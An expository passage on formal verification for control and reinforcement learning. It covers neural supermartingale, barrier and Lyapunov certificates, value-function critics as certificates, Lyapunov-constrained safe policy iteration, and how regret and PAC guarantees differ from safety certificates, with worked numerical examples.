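For a finite system with a fixed policy and known probabilities, the conditions of an RSM are linear inequalities in the values of V at each state. Linear programming is therefore a complete method, meaning that it finds an RSM if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. If a neural network replaces the list of values, the conditions are no longer linear in the weights, and this completeness is lost.

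The guarantee that remains for networks is about the check. If a particular V satisfies every condition with a margin, and falls by at least c on average where it has to, the verifier eventually accepts it as the mesh size τ shrinks, because the allowance τK shrinks too. For the one-number system with k = 0.7, the smallest fall outside the target is 0.25 and K is 3.04, so any mesh size below about 0.08 is small enough for the decrease condition, if the verifier computes the averages precisely.

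This guarantee doesn't apply to the loop, because the loop trains a new V before each check. If c shrinks or K grows from round to round, the grid may never become fine enough, even as it is refined.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, prove a similar result for certificates in continuous time. If some network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss tends to zero as the cells shrink, provided that the computed bounds become exact in the limit. Their loss also includes a small fixed margin in the decrease condition, so the network must satisfy that condition by more than this margin. The theorem assumes that such a network exists and does not show that training will find it.

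In principle, a program could list all networks of a given shape with rational weights and check more and more of them on finer and finer grids. If any network of that shape satisfies the conditions strictly, it still does after a small enough change to its weights, so one with rational weights also exists and the program will eventually find it. But a certificate network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 17,000 weights, so even with only two candidate values for each, there would be 2^17,000 networks to try. If no network of that shape works, the program never stops.

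All of these results also require that a certificate exists. Cao and colleagues showed for reach-avoid that a policy can meet its specification without having a certificate of the chosen type. Abate describes the study of when a certificate must exist as newer and less explored than the search for sufficient conditions.

### Building the verifier into the loss

A separate verifier adds computation and gives the learner feedback only after each round of training. Two methods from 2026 compute the loss from proven bounds over whole regions, so a loss of zero proves correctness without a separate verifier.

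For example, suppose the next state is x′ = 0.5x and V = x². The loss is computed by splitting the range from 1 to 3 into intervals, finding an upper bound on the change in V over each one, and adding up the positive bounds. The change in V is 0.25x² − x². If the whole range is treated as one interval, the upper bound is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, so the loss is 1.25. Splitting the range at 1.5 and 2 gives upper bounds of −0.44, −1.25 and −1.75. The loss is then zero, which proves that V decreases from every state in the range.

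Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, apply this to deterministic systems in continuous time with fixed dynamics. They represent regions as zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides that pass easily through the layers of a network. Their loss is

max(0, ε − B_low) + max(0, B_high) + Σ max(0, D_i + ε),

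where B_low is a lower bound on B over the unsafe set and B_high an upper bound over the initial set. The sum covers small regions that together contain every state where B = 0, and D_i is an upper bound on dB/dt in region i. If the loss is zero, B is a barrier certificate that strictly falls wherever it equals zero, which excludes faulty cases such as the earlier B = x³.

The level set B = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to enclose it again at each training step. The program starts with the whole state space, splits it repeatedly and discards the parts where the bounds on B exclude zero.

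Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested their method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each. It succeeded in every run. The closest competitor, FOSSIL, alternates training with checks by a solver. It succeeded in 70 percent of runs on a linear system with six variables, 80 percent on a linear system with eight, and 90 percent on a polynomial system with two. On the eight-variable system, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds on average and their method took 1.0 second. In their results, FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although they describe it as consistently slower. On one of those four, which has exponential dynamics, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and their method took 19.

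The perfect success rate also depends on the choice of network. In a separate comparison, no architecture worked best on all systems. The smallest, a single linear layer, succeeded every time on the four-variable linear system but never on the exponential one. The largest succeeded in up to 90 percent of runs on the exponential system but in at most half on the linear one. Someone with a new system would have to find a suitable network by trial and error, which takes time but cannot produce a false proof.

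### Policies for systems with continuous noise

Kong and colleagues use the same principle for stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts at every instant, and they also train policies. Their certificate is at most 1 on the initial states and at least β on the unsafe ones. Outside those and the target, its expected rate of change must be negative. As with a RASM, this proves reach-avoid with probability at least 1 − 1/β. If the state drifts at rate f and the noise has strength g, the expected rate of change in one dimension is

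f V′ + ½ g² V″.

The second derivative is necessary because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards, even without drift. A ReLU network has no second derivative where its linear pieces meet, so the method uses smooth activations. It expresses the expected rate of change as a larger network with the same weights, which standard bound propagation can handle.

The policy affects the loss through f, so minimising one loss over both sets of weights changes the policy only in ways that make it easier to certify. To limit the number of cells, the algorithm splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbours that pass by a wide margin. It can also start with a low required probability and raise it after each success. If it reaches its computing limit, it returns "UNSAT". This means only that the algorithm has not found a solution, whereas in an SMT solver it would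 mean that none exists.

Kong and colleagues trained policies and certificates for four systems, with a required probability of 0.95. A pendulum that had to swing up within torque limits took 291 seconds, and another two-variable system took 342 seconds. A noisy version of the three-variable Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, took nearly four hours. The hardest system was a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to pass safely from near-hover to forward flight. It took almost 23 hours and 167,411 cells. No simulated run of the four trained systems failed, so the true probabilities may be well above 0.95.

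They also certified fixed dynamics with two to five variables. The number of cells rose from 607 with two variables to 7,319 with three, 61,228 with four and 342,208 with five, and the time rose from 14 seconds to 32 hours. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains first and checks afterwards, ran out of memory with three variables. On the two-variable pendulum, however, it took 129 seconds, compared with 423 for the newer method.

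For ten variables, Kong and colleagues replace the proof with sampling. They keep the hidden layers fixed and optimise only the last one, which turns the conditions at the sampled states into a linear program. With a million states, this takes 94 seconds. If the samples are uniform, the resulting function violates its conditions on at most 0.013 percent of the state space, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. That could still be a large region, since a ten-dimensional cube with sides 41 percent as long as those of the whole space fills only 0.013 percent of it. They acknowledge that the bound on reach-avoid probability holds only if there are no violations.

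### Combining certificates for longer tasks

When one certificate is too hard to find, an engineer can divide the task. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) breaks a task into reach-avoid steps, such as crossing one room after another. The steps form a graph without cycles, and the learner trains a separate policy and RASM for each step it needs. Each step's initial set is the previous step's target set, because the step must start safely from every state in which the previous one can end.

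The risk of failure accumulates along the way. Five consecutive steps with a certified probability of 0.95 each give only 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for the whole task. Better bounds for single steps are therefore valuable. The 2023 method obtains them from the same certificates by treating the fall as a percentage. Where V is at most L = 1/(1 − ρ), a fall of c is a fall of at least the fraction c/L, so

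E[V(x′)] ≤ γV(x), with γ = 1 − c/L.

If V shrinks on average by a factor of γ per step and the system needs at least n steps to reach an unsafe state, the bound on its failure probability improves from 1/L to γⁿ/L. In the random walk, V = 2^(s−1) falls by 5 percent per step on average, and the walk needs at least nine steps to get from 1 to 10. The bound improves from 1 in 512 to 0.95⁹/512, or about 1 in 812, without any change to V. Over ten such tasks in a row, the certified risk would drop from about 2 percent to 1.2 percent.

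### Combining certificates for many agents

The number of state variables also grows with the number of robots or vehicles in a system. Zhou and colleagues give each agent i its own Lyapunov function V_i, which may rise because of its neighbours as long as the group as a whole converges. For two agents, suppose that

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Either function can rise for a while if the other is large. But adding the inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ changes at a rate of at most −(V₁ + V₂), so the sum shrinks exponentially and both agents reach their goals. In general, the proof needs positive weights that make the weighted sum of the functions always fall. Barrier functions for the agents satisfy similar linked inequalities. The verifier can then check each agent with its neighbours instead of the whole system at once.

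With the neural network verifier Marabou, the loop took 37 minutes for a platoon of three following vehicles and two hours for six. It timed out with 30 and 300 following vehicles. These checks used learned models of the dynamics, and Zhou and colleagues measured the models' errors only at grid points.

They nevertheless report a certified platoon of 300 vehicles, arguing that the controllers and certificates for three vehicles carry over to any larger platoon with the same local structure. But the theorem they cite, as stated, allows transfer only to a system no larger than the certified one. It requires each vehicle in the new system to correspond to a *different* vehicle in the certified one, which is impossible when the new system has 300 vehicles and the certified one has three.

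Local structure alone can also be insufficient. Suppose that, in a line of agents, each agent's function changes at a rate equal to the sum of its immediate neighbours' values minus 1.5 times its own value. With three agents, the weights 1, 1.4 and 1 make the weighted sum of the functions fall, but with four agents no positive weights do, even though each agent follows the same kind of rule. If each vehicle's inequality involves only the vehicles ahead of it, suitable weights exist for a line of any length. A valid theorem for large platoons would need some such condition.

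### The largest certified systems

The table lists the largest systems for which each method produced a full certificate. It leaves out guarantees that hold only on sampled states or rely on transfer to a larger system.

| Method | Type of system | What it trains | Largest system | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | random, discrete time | policy and certificate | 4 variables, in 5 of 10 runs | up to 90 minutes |
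| Kong and colleagues | random, continuous time | policy and certificate | 3 variables | 23 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | random, continuous time | certificate only | 5 variables | 32 hours |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | deterministic, continuous time | certificate only | 9 variables | 1.1 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | deterministic, learned model | policy and certificates | 6 vehicles with 2 variables each | 2 hours |

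The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The nine-variable system took about a second, while the two-variable exponential system took 19 seconds with the same method. Kranzlmüller and colleagues find that the required network size depends more on the system's dynamics than on its dimension. Noise and a trainable policy make the problem harder, and the systems certified under both conditions have at most four variables.

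Runs typically fail because the initial policy is too poor, the network is the wrong size, or there are too many cells for the available time or memory. Ordinary training on samples also tends to leave small violations of the certificate conditions. Kong and colleagues tested their pre-trained certificates at every sampled state before optimising the last layer. In all six cases, at least one state violated the conditions.

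## Can reinforcement learning itself produce the certificate?

The loops in the last section train one network purely as a certificate. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a function over states, the critic, which estimates the value function of the current policy. Value functions and certificates both satisfy a condition that relates their value at one state to their average value at the next. For some rewards, the Bellman equation implies the certificate condition, so a critic without errors would be a certificate without extra training.

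### The hitting time as a certificate

Suppose that every step before the target costs 1, without discounting. The expected total cost from a state x is then the average number of steps until arrival, or expected hitting time, H(x). It is zero on the target, and everywhere else the Bellman equation is

H(x) = 1 + E[H(x′)].

So H falls by exactly 1 per step on average and is never negative, which makes it an RSM wherever it is finite. For the warehouse robot on the detour, H is 10/9 in the corridor and 19/9 at the start. H is infinite in the stairwell, which fits the earlier finding that the full four-state model has no RSM.

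The same idea works in deterministic control. If each step costs x² and the next state is 0.5x, the total cost from x is 4x²/3. This total falls by x² at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. Kushwaha and Biron describe several methods that treat a learned value function as a candidate Lyapunov function. They caution that the stability proofs often rely on restrictive assumptions about approximation errors or the type of dynamics.

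A hitting time is defined for one policy, so it may prove nothing about the next policy the learner tries. In one of its proofs, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the longest expected time that any policy in a chosen set can take to finish. Where this time is finite, it falls by at least 1 per step on average under *every* policy in the set. A learner that stays within the set can therefore change its policy without a new proof that it will finish.

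The tightest RASM for the random walk combined a function whose average stays constant with a small multiple of one whose average falls. Value functions provide both parts for other systems. Let F(x) be the probability that a run becomes unsafe before it reaches the target, and let H(x) now be the expected number of steps until either happens. F is the expected total reward if entering the unsafe set earns 1 and ends the run, so it is a value function too. For any β > 0, F + βH falls by β per step on average and equals 1 at the unsafe states. Dividing it by its value at the initial state gives a RASM, which bounds the probability of failure by F + βH at that state.

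This bound exceeds the true probability by only βH, so exact value functions can make it as tight as desired if the average run length is finite.

### Discounted values for temporal-logic tasks

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, which keeps every value finite but changes the Bellman equation. In 2026, Abate and colleagues proved that discounted values can still provide certificates for temporal-logic tasks that a policy completes with probability 1. The certificate is a constant minus the value function, because values rise as reward gets closer and a certificate has to fall.

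Abate and colleagues give two rewards with which reinforcement learning produces a Streett supermartingale. This function is defined for a pair of sets (A, B), where the run must visit A finitely often or B infinitely often. On average, it falls by a fixed amount at each step from a state in A but outside B, and it does not rise from a state outside both sets.

The absorbing-set reward pays 1 at every state in B and at every state from which the run will never visit A or B again. It pays 0 everywhere else. The theorem for this reward has three assumptions:

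- There is a supporting invariant, a set that contains the initial states and that the run never leaves.
- From every state in the invariant, the run reaches a state that pays 1 with probability 1.
- From every state of the invariant in A outside B, it does so within N steps on average, for some fixed N.

Then W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is a Streett supermartingale for (A, B).

To see why, take a state x that pays nothing. The Bellman equation there is V(x) = γE[V(x′)], so

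E[V(x′)] − V(x) = (1 − γ)E[V(x′)].

The right side is positive because the next state is one step closer to a reward, which removes one factor of γ. If the average wait from x is at most N steps, the average of V at the next state is at least γ^(N−1), because the average of γ^t is at least γ raised to the average of t. So W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(N−1) on average. Once the run has left A and B for good, every step gives a reward of 1 and W stays at zero. In B, W may rise, but it always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

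The difficulty is knowing from which states the run will never visit A or B again. That depends on the policy's behaviour over an infinite future, which is much of what the certificate is supposed to prove. Abate and colleagues say that computing these states is generally unrealistic, but they identify one important exception. If the task is to visit a target set infinitely often, the reward is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. Some existing reinforcement learning methods for temporal logic put their tasks into this form.

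The penalty reward avoids the problem by paying r_B in B, charging r_A in A outside B, and giving 0 elsewhere. Discounting applies only at states in A or B. The theorem again needs a supporting invariant, but N now limits the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B. It also requires

r_B / r_A ≥ (γ^(−(N+1)) − 1) / (1 − γ),

so that the reward for reaching B outweighs the penalties collected on the way. This prevents V from becoming too negative, and W = r_B/(1 − γ) − V then falls by at least r_Aγ^N on average in A outside B. At states outside both sets there is neither reward nor discounting, so the average of W does not change.

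Abate and colleagues say that the penalty reward requires only the specification. But the required ratio depends on N, which is a property of the policy. For N = 7, the ratio must be at least 8.4 with γ = 0.99 and at least 13.2 with γ = 0.9. If N is unknown, the designer has to guess a large enough ratio and then check whether the finished certificate is valid. The partial discounting also complicates learning. Standard convergence proofs assume that each update shrinks errors by a factor of γ, but here errors shrink only over several updates. Abate and colleagues leave the practical consequences open.

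One of the paper's examples is the earlier noisy system x′ = 0.5x + w, now starting at 100. The state has to settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1, and it does so within seven steps, whatever the noise. Here A means "not yet settled, or already failed", and B is empty. The absorbing-set reward is 1 per step once the state has settled. W is then the discounted number of steps left before the state settles, and each of those steps lowers it by at least γ⁶, which is about 0.53 when γ = 0.9.

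A penalty of 1 for each step before the state settles gives the same function plus a constant. As γ approaches 1, the discounted count of these steps approaches the expected hitting time.

### Tests on a slippery grid

Abate and colleagues tested their theorems on a 20-by-20 maze with a slippery floor. A move takes the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. They used eight specifications, ranging from "reach zone b" to "keep returning to zones a and b and never enter a hole". For each, they chose one policy that meets the specification with probability 1 and another that does not. They computed the exact value functions by solving the Bellman equation as a system of linear equations. They used the set of all states the policy could reach as the supporting invariant and checked the certificate conditions at each of those states.

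The certificates passed for all eight policies that met their specifications and failed for the other eight. These results matched those from PRISM, an established program that computes the probability of meeting a specification directly from a finite model. The probability was 1 for each policy in the first group and between 0.02 and 0.83 for those in the second.

This is a useful check on the theory, but PRISM could already settle all of these cases. The value functions were also computed from known transition probabilities rather than learned. Abate and colleagues left neural networks and infinite or continuous state spaces, where certificates are most needed, for future work.

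### How accurate the critic has to be

A critic trained on samples only approximates the value function. A simple example shows how much error a certificate can tolerate. In a deterministic chain, every step leads one state closer to an absorbing target, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. At distance n from the target, the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, so W falls by 0.9^(n−1) on the next step.

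Suppose each learned value can be wrong by up to e in either direction. In the worst case, W is too low by e at the current state and too high by e at the next one, so the decrease shrinks by 2e. The learned W is guaranteed to decrease only if 2e is smaller than 0.9^(n−1).

| Distance to target | Exact fall in W | Error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.0057 | 0.0029 |
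| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.000015 |

The values range from 0 to 10, so 100 steps from the target the critic's error must be less than two millionths of that range. A critic with an error of 0.01 would be good enough for most purposes in reinforcement learning, but it would not be a reliable certificate more than about 38 steps from the target.

Raising γ to 0.99 lets the certificate tolerate much larger errors. At a distance of 100, the value then falls by 0.37, which allows an error of about 0.18, although the values now range up to 100. The undiscounted hitting time falls by 1 everywhere and tolerates any error below 0.5. But it grows without limit with distance and is infinite wherever the policy might never arrive, so it can be hard to learn.

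The bound of 2e is pessimistic if neighbouring states have similar errors. If every value is too high by the same amount, for example, the differences between them are still exact. Training does not ensure this, however. A critic usually learns by reducing the Bellman error, which is the difference δ between the two sides of the Bellman equation, averaged over the states in the data. At a state without reward, δ = V(x) − γE[V(x′)], and W falls on average exactly when

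δ < (1 − γ)V(x).

This has to hold at every relevant state, but a critic with a tiny average error can still violate it at states that are far from the target or rarely visited. Kushwaha and Biron raise the same concern about learned Lyapunov critics, which may satisfy their conditions only on data like that seen in training.

In some places a certificate has no tolerance for error. Under the penalty reward, the average of W is exactly constant outside A and B, so even a very small error can make it rise where it must not. The absorbing-set reward has the same weakness in the region where the run has left A and B for good, although an engineer who knows that region can set W to zero there.

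A learned critic therefore needs a separate check, like any other candidate certificate. Abate and colleagues point out that if the critic passes, the proof is valid even if nobody can confirm the theorem's assumptions. For a continuous system, the check may take a lot of computation. The grid verifier described earlier can accept a state only if the fall there exceeds its allowance τK, so a fall of 0.00003 would require an extremely fine grid. If the check fails, either the policy does not complete the task or the critic is too inaccurate. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct such errors.

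### Lyapunov functions that keep a policy within a cost limit

A Lyapunov function can also guide learning by restricting how the learner may change its policy. Chow and colleagues developed this approach for constrained MDPs, in which a policy's expected total cost must stay within a limit d₀. The more usual Lagrangian method adds the cost to the objective with an adjustable weight. It guarantees compliance with the limit only after convergence, so earlier policies may exceed the limit, which is a serious drawback if a real robot has to run them.

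Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already respects the limit. Let d(x) be the cost at state x. Their Lyapunov function L is nonnegative, zero where the run ends, and at most d₀ at the initial state x₀. At every other state where the run continues, including x₀, it satisfies

d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

under the baseline policy. One can think of L(x) as the budget for all costs from x onwards. Each step uses up some of it, and the average budget at the next state must fit within what is left. Applying the inequality again and again until the run ends shows that the expected total cost from x is at most L(x). The argument does not depend on where the policy came from. *Any* policy that satisfies the inequality at every state has an expected cost of at most L(x₀), and therefore at most d₀.

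The baseline's own expected cost satisfies the inequality exactly, but it leaves little room for a different policy. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε to the cost of each step, as large as the limit permits. If the allowance is the same at every state, it is

ε = (d₀ − expected cost of the baseline) / (expected number of steps under the baseline).

The function L is the baseline's expected total of costs and allowances. The learner then chooses new action probabilities in each state that optimize the main objective while satisfying the inequality. For a finite set of actions, this is a small linear program. The resulting policy becomes the next baseline.

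Every update stays within the limit if the calculations are exact. The old policy satisfies the inequality with ε to spare, so the linear programs always have a solution. The new policy satisfies the inequality at every state, so its expected cost is also at most d₀, and the same argument applies in the next round. The objective never gets worse, because keeping the old policy is always an option.

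The warehouse robot provides a small example. Let a fall cost 1, set d₀ = 0.02, and let the objective be to finish in as few steps as possible. The detour never causes a fall and takes 19/9 steps on average, so ε is about 0.0095. This makes L equal to 0.02 at the start and about 0.0105 in the corridor. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, the inequality at the start is

0.05p + 0.0105(1 − p) ≤ 0.02,

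which allows p to be at most 0.24. In the second round the limit on p rises to 0.336, in the third to 0.374, and it approaches 0.4. At p = 0.4, the probability of a fall is exactly 0.02, and no policy within the limit is faster.

In this case the updates approach the best allowed policy, but they are not guaranteed to do so in general. Chow and colleagues prove that their construction can include an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check, because it requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from a policy that has not yet been found.

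### What a limit on expected cost guarantees

A fall ends the robot's run, so its expected cost is the same as its probability of falling. If costs can occur repeatedly in a run, the two differ. A limit of five collisions per run on average would allow a policy that collides 50 times in one run out of ten and never in the others.

Chow and colleagues show how to limit a probability instead. They add a state variable that records whether the run has entered a hazardous region, and they assign a cost only to the first entry, so the expected cost is the probability of ever entering the region. Before the run enters the region, the conditions on L match the earlier supermartingale conditions for safety, with d₀ = 1 − ρ. A constrained MDP can therefore lead to the same kind of guarantee as a certificate if the designer chooses the cost this way and L satisfies its inequality exactly.

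### From tables to networks

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, where the agent had to reach a destination quickly. Each move went to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05, and every step on an obstacle added 1 to the cost. When the transition probabilities were known, the update described above, which they call safe policy iteration, produced policies that stayed within the cost limit and performed well at every obstacle density they tried. The Lagrangian method came close to the best performance in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common. Four methods that were more cautious stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the initial policy.

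Linear programming can also find the optimal policy for a finite constrained MDP directly, but it is slow. On a 60-by-60 grid, it took more than 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds (60 rounds of about 25 seconds each).

Chow and colleagues also built versions with neural networks for cases where the transition probabilities are unknown. One network estimates the expected cost and another the expected number of remaining steps, and the two estimates are combined to estimate L. The algorithm solves the linear programs for a batch of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. In the grid experiments, these versions started from random policies. Once they found a policy within the limit, all later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian method violated the constraint more often during training.

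These results are encouraging, but the proof no longer applies because a random initial policy may exceed the limit, the estimate of L contains errors, and the policy network only approximates the solutions of the linear programs. Chow and colleagues expect the safety property to still hold if the approximation errors are low, but the algorithm does not check the inequality at every state.

Small violations can add up over a long run. If the new policy violates the inequality by up to η at each state, its expected cost can exceed L(x₀) by up to η times the expected number of steps. With runs of 200 steps, the maximum in the planning experiments, an error of 0.01 per step could raise the expected cost from 5 to 7.

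The 2018 algorithms choose from a finite list of actions, which does not suit a robot with continuously variable motors. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses continuous actions. According to Kushwaha and Biron, it either adjusts the policy's parameters after an update to satisfy the Lyapunov constraint, or corrects each action before the robot carries it out. They report that it was tested in simulation and in real indoor navigation.

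Their review also describes problems with such corrections. Sometimes no action satisfies the constraint, and the corrections can bias the updates and slow learning. Strict constraints can discourage exploration so much that the policy stays safe but performs poorly. Many of these methods also need a safe policy or a known safe region to begin with. Kushwaha and Biron consider safe exploration without either a critical gap, especially for real robots, where failures are costly.

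## How do regret and PAC guarantees differ from certificates?

A certificate proves something about a finished policy, whereas regret and PAC guarantees describe the learning process. Regret guarantees bound how much reward an algorithm loses while it explores an unknown environment, and PAC guarantees bound how many attempts it needs before it acts almost as well as possible. These theorems also hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", and researchers call them guarantees too, so readers can easily mistake a result about reward for a safety claim.

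### Regret and three kinds of PAC guarantee

In the usual setting, there are S states and A actions, both finite in number, and the learner does not know the transition probabilities. It acts in K episodes of H steps each. Every step gives a reward between 0 and 1, without discounting, so the return of an episode lies between 0 and H. Before each episode the learner chooses a policy. The gap of that episode is the best possible expected return minus the expected return of the chosen policy. Four kinds of guarantee limit these gaps:

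- **Regret** is the sum of the gaps over all K episodes. A theorem may bound its expected value, or bound it with data confidence 1 − δ.
- **Mistake-style PAC** fixes an accuracy ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap exceeds ε in at most a stated number of episodes.
- **Output-style PAC** also fixes ε. The algorithm stops after a bounded number of episodes and returns one policy, whose gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
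- **Uniform-PAC**, which Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, introduced, limits the number of mistakes for every ε at once, with a single failure probability δ.

Three hypothetical learners show how much the choice of measure matters. Learner A has a gap of 0.1 in every episode. Learner B has a gap of 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and acts optimally in all other episodes. Learner C has a gap of 1/√k in episode k.

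| Learner | Regret after a million episodes | Episodes with a gap above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | none |
| B | 1,000 | infinitely many |
| C | about 2,000 | 99 |

Learner A satisfies a mistake-style PAC bound for ε = 0.1 but never improves. Learner B has the lowest regret but keeps making the largest mistake indefinitely. Only learner C satisfies a Uniform-PAC bound, because for every ε, its gap exceeds ε in fewer than 1/ε² episodes.

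### Which guarantee implies which

A Uniform-PAC bound implies the other kinds. It gives a mistake-style bound for each ε and implies that the gaps converge to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. It also limits regret, because if at most C/ε² gaps exceed ε for every ε, then the j-th largest gap is at most √(C/j), and the sum of the K largest is at most about 2√(CK).

A mistake-style bound for a single ε gives a much weaker regret guarantee. If it allows 1/ε² mistakes, each adding at most H to the regret, the regret after K episodes is at most H/ε² + εK. With the best choice of ε, this bound grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K, and the designer has to choose that ε in advance for a particular K. For a fixed ε, regret can grow in proportion to K, as it does for learner A.

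A regret bound does not limit the number of mistakes, as learner B shows, but it does lead to an output-style guarantee. If an algorithm picks one of its K policies at random, the average gap of that policy is the regret divided by K. By Markov's inequality, its gap is at most twice this average with probability at least one half. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, repeat the procedure about log(1/δ) times, test the selected policies and return the best one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, point out that the reverse fails, because an output-style guarantee covers only the returned policy and the algorithm may act arbitrarily badly until it stops.

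Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill prove that no algorithm can guarantee, on every problem, both a finite mistake bound for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than K. Their proof uses only a choice between two actions with random rewards. To make finitely many mistakes, the learner must eventually stop trying the action that looks worse. With some small probability that action is the better one, and the learner then loses a fixed amount in every later episode. Uniform-PAC avoids the conflict because it limits regret with probability 1 − δ rather than on average.

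### How optimism leads to a bound

Most of these bounds come from one idea, which researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts as if each action were as good as the data still allow. UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017 that many later ones modify, does this before every episode:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward of each action in each state. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often.
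3. It works backwards from the last step. The upper estimate of an action's value is its reward, plus the bonus, plus the estimated average of the upper estimates at the next state. A cap keeps it at or below the maximum possible return.
4. It plays the action with the highest upper estimate in every state.

If the bonuses are large enough to cover the errors in the estimated probabilities, induction from the last step to the first shows that the upper estimates are at least as high as the true optimal values. The gap of an episode is then at most the upper estimate at the starting state minus the true value of the policy, which is roughly the total bonus the policy collects on an average run. The learner can therefore lose much in an episode only by taking actions it has rarely tried, and taking them reduces their bonuses.

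Adding up the bonuses gives the regret. After n visits, the bonus is about √(vℓ/n), where v is the variance of the optimal value at the next state and ℓ is a logarithmic factor. The bonuses over N visits add up to about 2√(Nvℓ). If the transition probabilities depend on the step within the episode, there are HSA combinations of step, state and action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over all of them is at most 2√(ℓ · HSA · Σ Nv). Σ Nv is at most about H²K, because the variances along one episode add up to roughly the variance of a return that lies between 0 and H. The regret is therefore of order √(ℓH³SAK).

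Uniform-PAC requires a different bonus. In UCBVI and similar algorithms, ℓ grows with the total number of episodes, so the bonus of an abandoned action slowly rises until the learner tries the action again. This repeats forever, so the learner makes infinitely many mistakes. UBEV, from Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, uses a width of about √((log log n)/n), which depends only on the number of visits n and stays constant until the learner tries the action again.

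### Current rates and the extra factor of H

The derivation above also shows why published rates differ by a power of H. If the transition probabilities are stationary, meaning the same at every step, the learner can pool its observations from all H steps of an episode. Only SA combinations remain, and the regret falls to √(ℓH²SAK). Equivalently, treating "state s at step h" as a separate state turns a stage-dependent problem with S states into a stationary one with HS states, and replacing S by HS in the stationary rate restores the missing factor of √H. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this additional √H as the usual difference in regret between the two cases.

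The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column uses 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, which is 1 percent of the maximum return.

| Transitions | Regret | Episodes for a gap of at most ε | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-dependent | √(H³SAK) | H³SA/ε² | 8 million |
| Stationary | √(H²SAK) | H²SA/ε² | 800,000 |

No algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves the lower bounds for stage-dependent transitions and shows that the same proofs, adapted to stationary transitions, give the rate in the second row. Posterior sampling draws a plausible model at random and follows the best policy for it. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its regret, averaged over a prior distribution of models, also reaches the stationary rate up to logarithmic factors.

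The remaining H in the stationary regret comes only from the scale of the rewards. If the *total* reward of an episode is at most 1, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues obtain a regret of about √(SAK) + S⁸A³, however long the episodes are. By this measure, a long task is no harder to learn than a single decision. However, with 20 states and 4 actions, the second term is about 1.6 trillion. Regret cannot exceed K here, so the bound is uninformative until K exceeds that number.

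Such terms are common, and many researchers have recently tried to remove them. The original bound for UCBVI reached the best rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 32 million in the example. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved the stage-dependent rate for every K, up to logarithms. But for a million episodes of the example with δ = 0.05, those logarithms multiply the rate by about 2,700, so even with a constant of 1, the bound would exceed HK, the most that any learner can lose.

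In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues were the first to remove the logarithms from the leading term. In their algorithm, the logarithm inside the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. The smaller bonuses sometimes let an upper estimate fall below the true value, so the proof must show that these shortfalls stay small on average. The result closes a long-standing gap in the theory, but the algorithm as stated would be useless on the example. One part of its bonus has a constant of 4,096 and is still about 550 after a million visits, while the maximum return is 10. Every upper estimate would stay at its cap for the whole million episodes, so the data would never affect the choice of action. Zamir and colleagues expect that the constants could be much smaller.

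### What a small gap permits

Suppose a failure reduces the return by 1 unit and the best policy never fails. A policy within 0.01 of optimal may fail in one run out of 100, or in one out of 200 if it also loses 0.005 through delay. If the best policy takes risks, even a policy with a gap of zero can still fail. The reward-maximising policy for the warehouse robot, for example, falls down the stairs in 5 percent of its runs.

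Under the same assumptions, a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes allows 1,000 failures on average. The bound is the same whether the failures all happen in the first 1,000 episodes, while engineers are watching, or are spread over the whole period, as with learner B.

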